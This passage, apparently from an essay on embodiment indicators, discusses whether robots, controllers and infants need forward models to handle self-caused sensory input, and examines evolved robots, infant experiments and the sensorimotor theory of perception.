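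The experiment is a limited comparison of strategies that predict and strategies that don't. Each sensor neuron's output flattens out when its input is strong, and no other neuron can feed into it. A predicting network would therefore have to subtract the disturbance after some information had been lost, which may have made subtraction harder. The networks were also small and started from an ancestor that already did the task well. The results show that a robot can cope without prediction, but not how often evolution or training would produce such a robot.

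### What would separate these agents from predicting ones

The same problem applies to robot policies. A robot's behaviour is a mapping from what it has sensed and done to what it does next, and a network without a forward model could implement any mapping that a forward model helps to produce, as the lookup table example showed for choices among goals.

A controller can recover from a disturbance without predicting the effects of its actions. For example, a gripper might have to keep a cup at position 5 on a belt that moves it −1 at each step. A controller that combines the current error with a running total of past errors will, with suitable settings, end up pushing +1 at every step, as would a robot with a perfect forward model. The running total settles at a value that reflects the belt's speed, so a probe could read that speed from the controller, but the controller contains no prediction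 of where the cup would go if the gripper pushed left.

Adaptation is no better as evidence of prediction, because a reward learner like Xu and Triesch's slowly changes legs if the experimenter moves the ribbon to the other leg. The speed of the change is more informative. If each failed kick lowers a leg's chance of moving by half a percentage point, going from 80% to 20% takes 120 failures. An agent that plans with a forward model could switch legs after a few failures, once it has corrected its model. If its goal became keeping the toy still, it could change its behaviour without any failures. Competence across many goals, which the theorem on goal-directed agents requires, is therefore better evidence of a model than competence at one.

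*Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* describes a test of this kind for infants. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months heard one sound whenever they touched a panel and another sound unrelated to their behaviour. Later they touched the panel faster after hearing the sound they had produced. The babybot's rule has no link from an effect back to the action that causes it. A habit could explain the infants' result, though, because an infant who touches the panel repeatedly hears the sound just before the next touch.

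Substituting a command and replaying fixed images remain the most direct tests. The babybot has no forecast that could change with a substituted command, and the agent with a preferred amount of movement responds the same way to the same images whatever command came before them. The light-seeking robot is harder to test by replay because its strategies work by shaping what it senses, which it cannot do during a replay. It might fail the test even though it handles self-caused input well when free to move.

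Garner and Egbert give a related example from Beer and Williams. A simulated robot had to remember a cue and compare it with a later one. When it could move, it stored the cue in its position relative to its surroundings. The information stayed in its neurons only when the experimenters prevented it from moving during the cue. A test that holds a robot still may therefore favour internal models that the robot would not otherwise need.

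### Mastery without a model

Some theorists of perception would say that a forecast is the wrong thing to look for. In the sensorimotor account that Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë set out in 2001, perceiving consists in practical mastery of the regular ways sensory input changes with movement. Knowing how a cup looks from different sides is then more like knowing how to ride a bicycle than like picturing each side in advance. Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues similarly write in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) that interaction forms information, instead of the environment supplying it for the agent to decode.

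From this point of view, the light-seeking robot is a success. It exploits the regular relation between its driving and its sensor readings, and its behaviour fails when that relation disappears. Critics reply that its task is too easy. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves absent or counterfactual things, or requires an agent to treat very similar inputs differently. Garner and Egbert agree that their task is not representation-hungry and consider that the point of the study. They argue that in everyday life an agent seldom has to distinguish identical inputs, because its own activity makes them different. They accept that truly identical inputs may require an internal model, and that laboratory experiments usually present such inputs.

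Agents that pass behavioural tests without predicting pose a difficulty for the embodiment indicator, which requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs. If a "model" is any internal state that reflects this relationship and guides action, the light-seeking robot might qualify, and so might the controller with a running total of errors. If a model must correctly predict the input that would follow a substituted command, neither qualifies, and the indicator excludes agents that a sensorimotor theorist might regard as good examples of embodiment. The broad reading makes the indicator so easy to meet that meeting it is little evidence. The narrow reading is testable, but using it means assuming that the sensorimotor theorist is wrong about what matters.

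Not all sensorimotor theorists reject prediction. O'Regan is a co-author of the infant model by Spisak and colleagues, who assume that predicting the outcome of one's actions is basic to how infants deal with the world. The indicator that Chandaria and colleagues base on mastery of sensorimotor contingencies also requires predictions, and surprise when the usual relations break down. The light-seeking robot would probably fall short of that standard too, because its network's connections never changed, so it could not learn a new relation when the old one failed. Infants in the mobile experiment learn a new relation within minutes.
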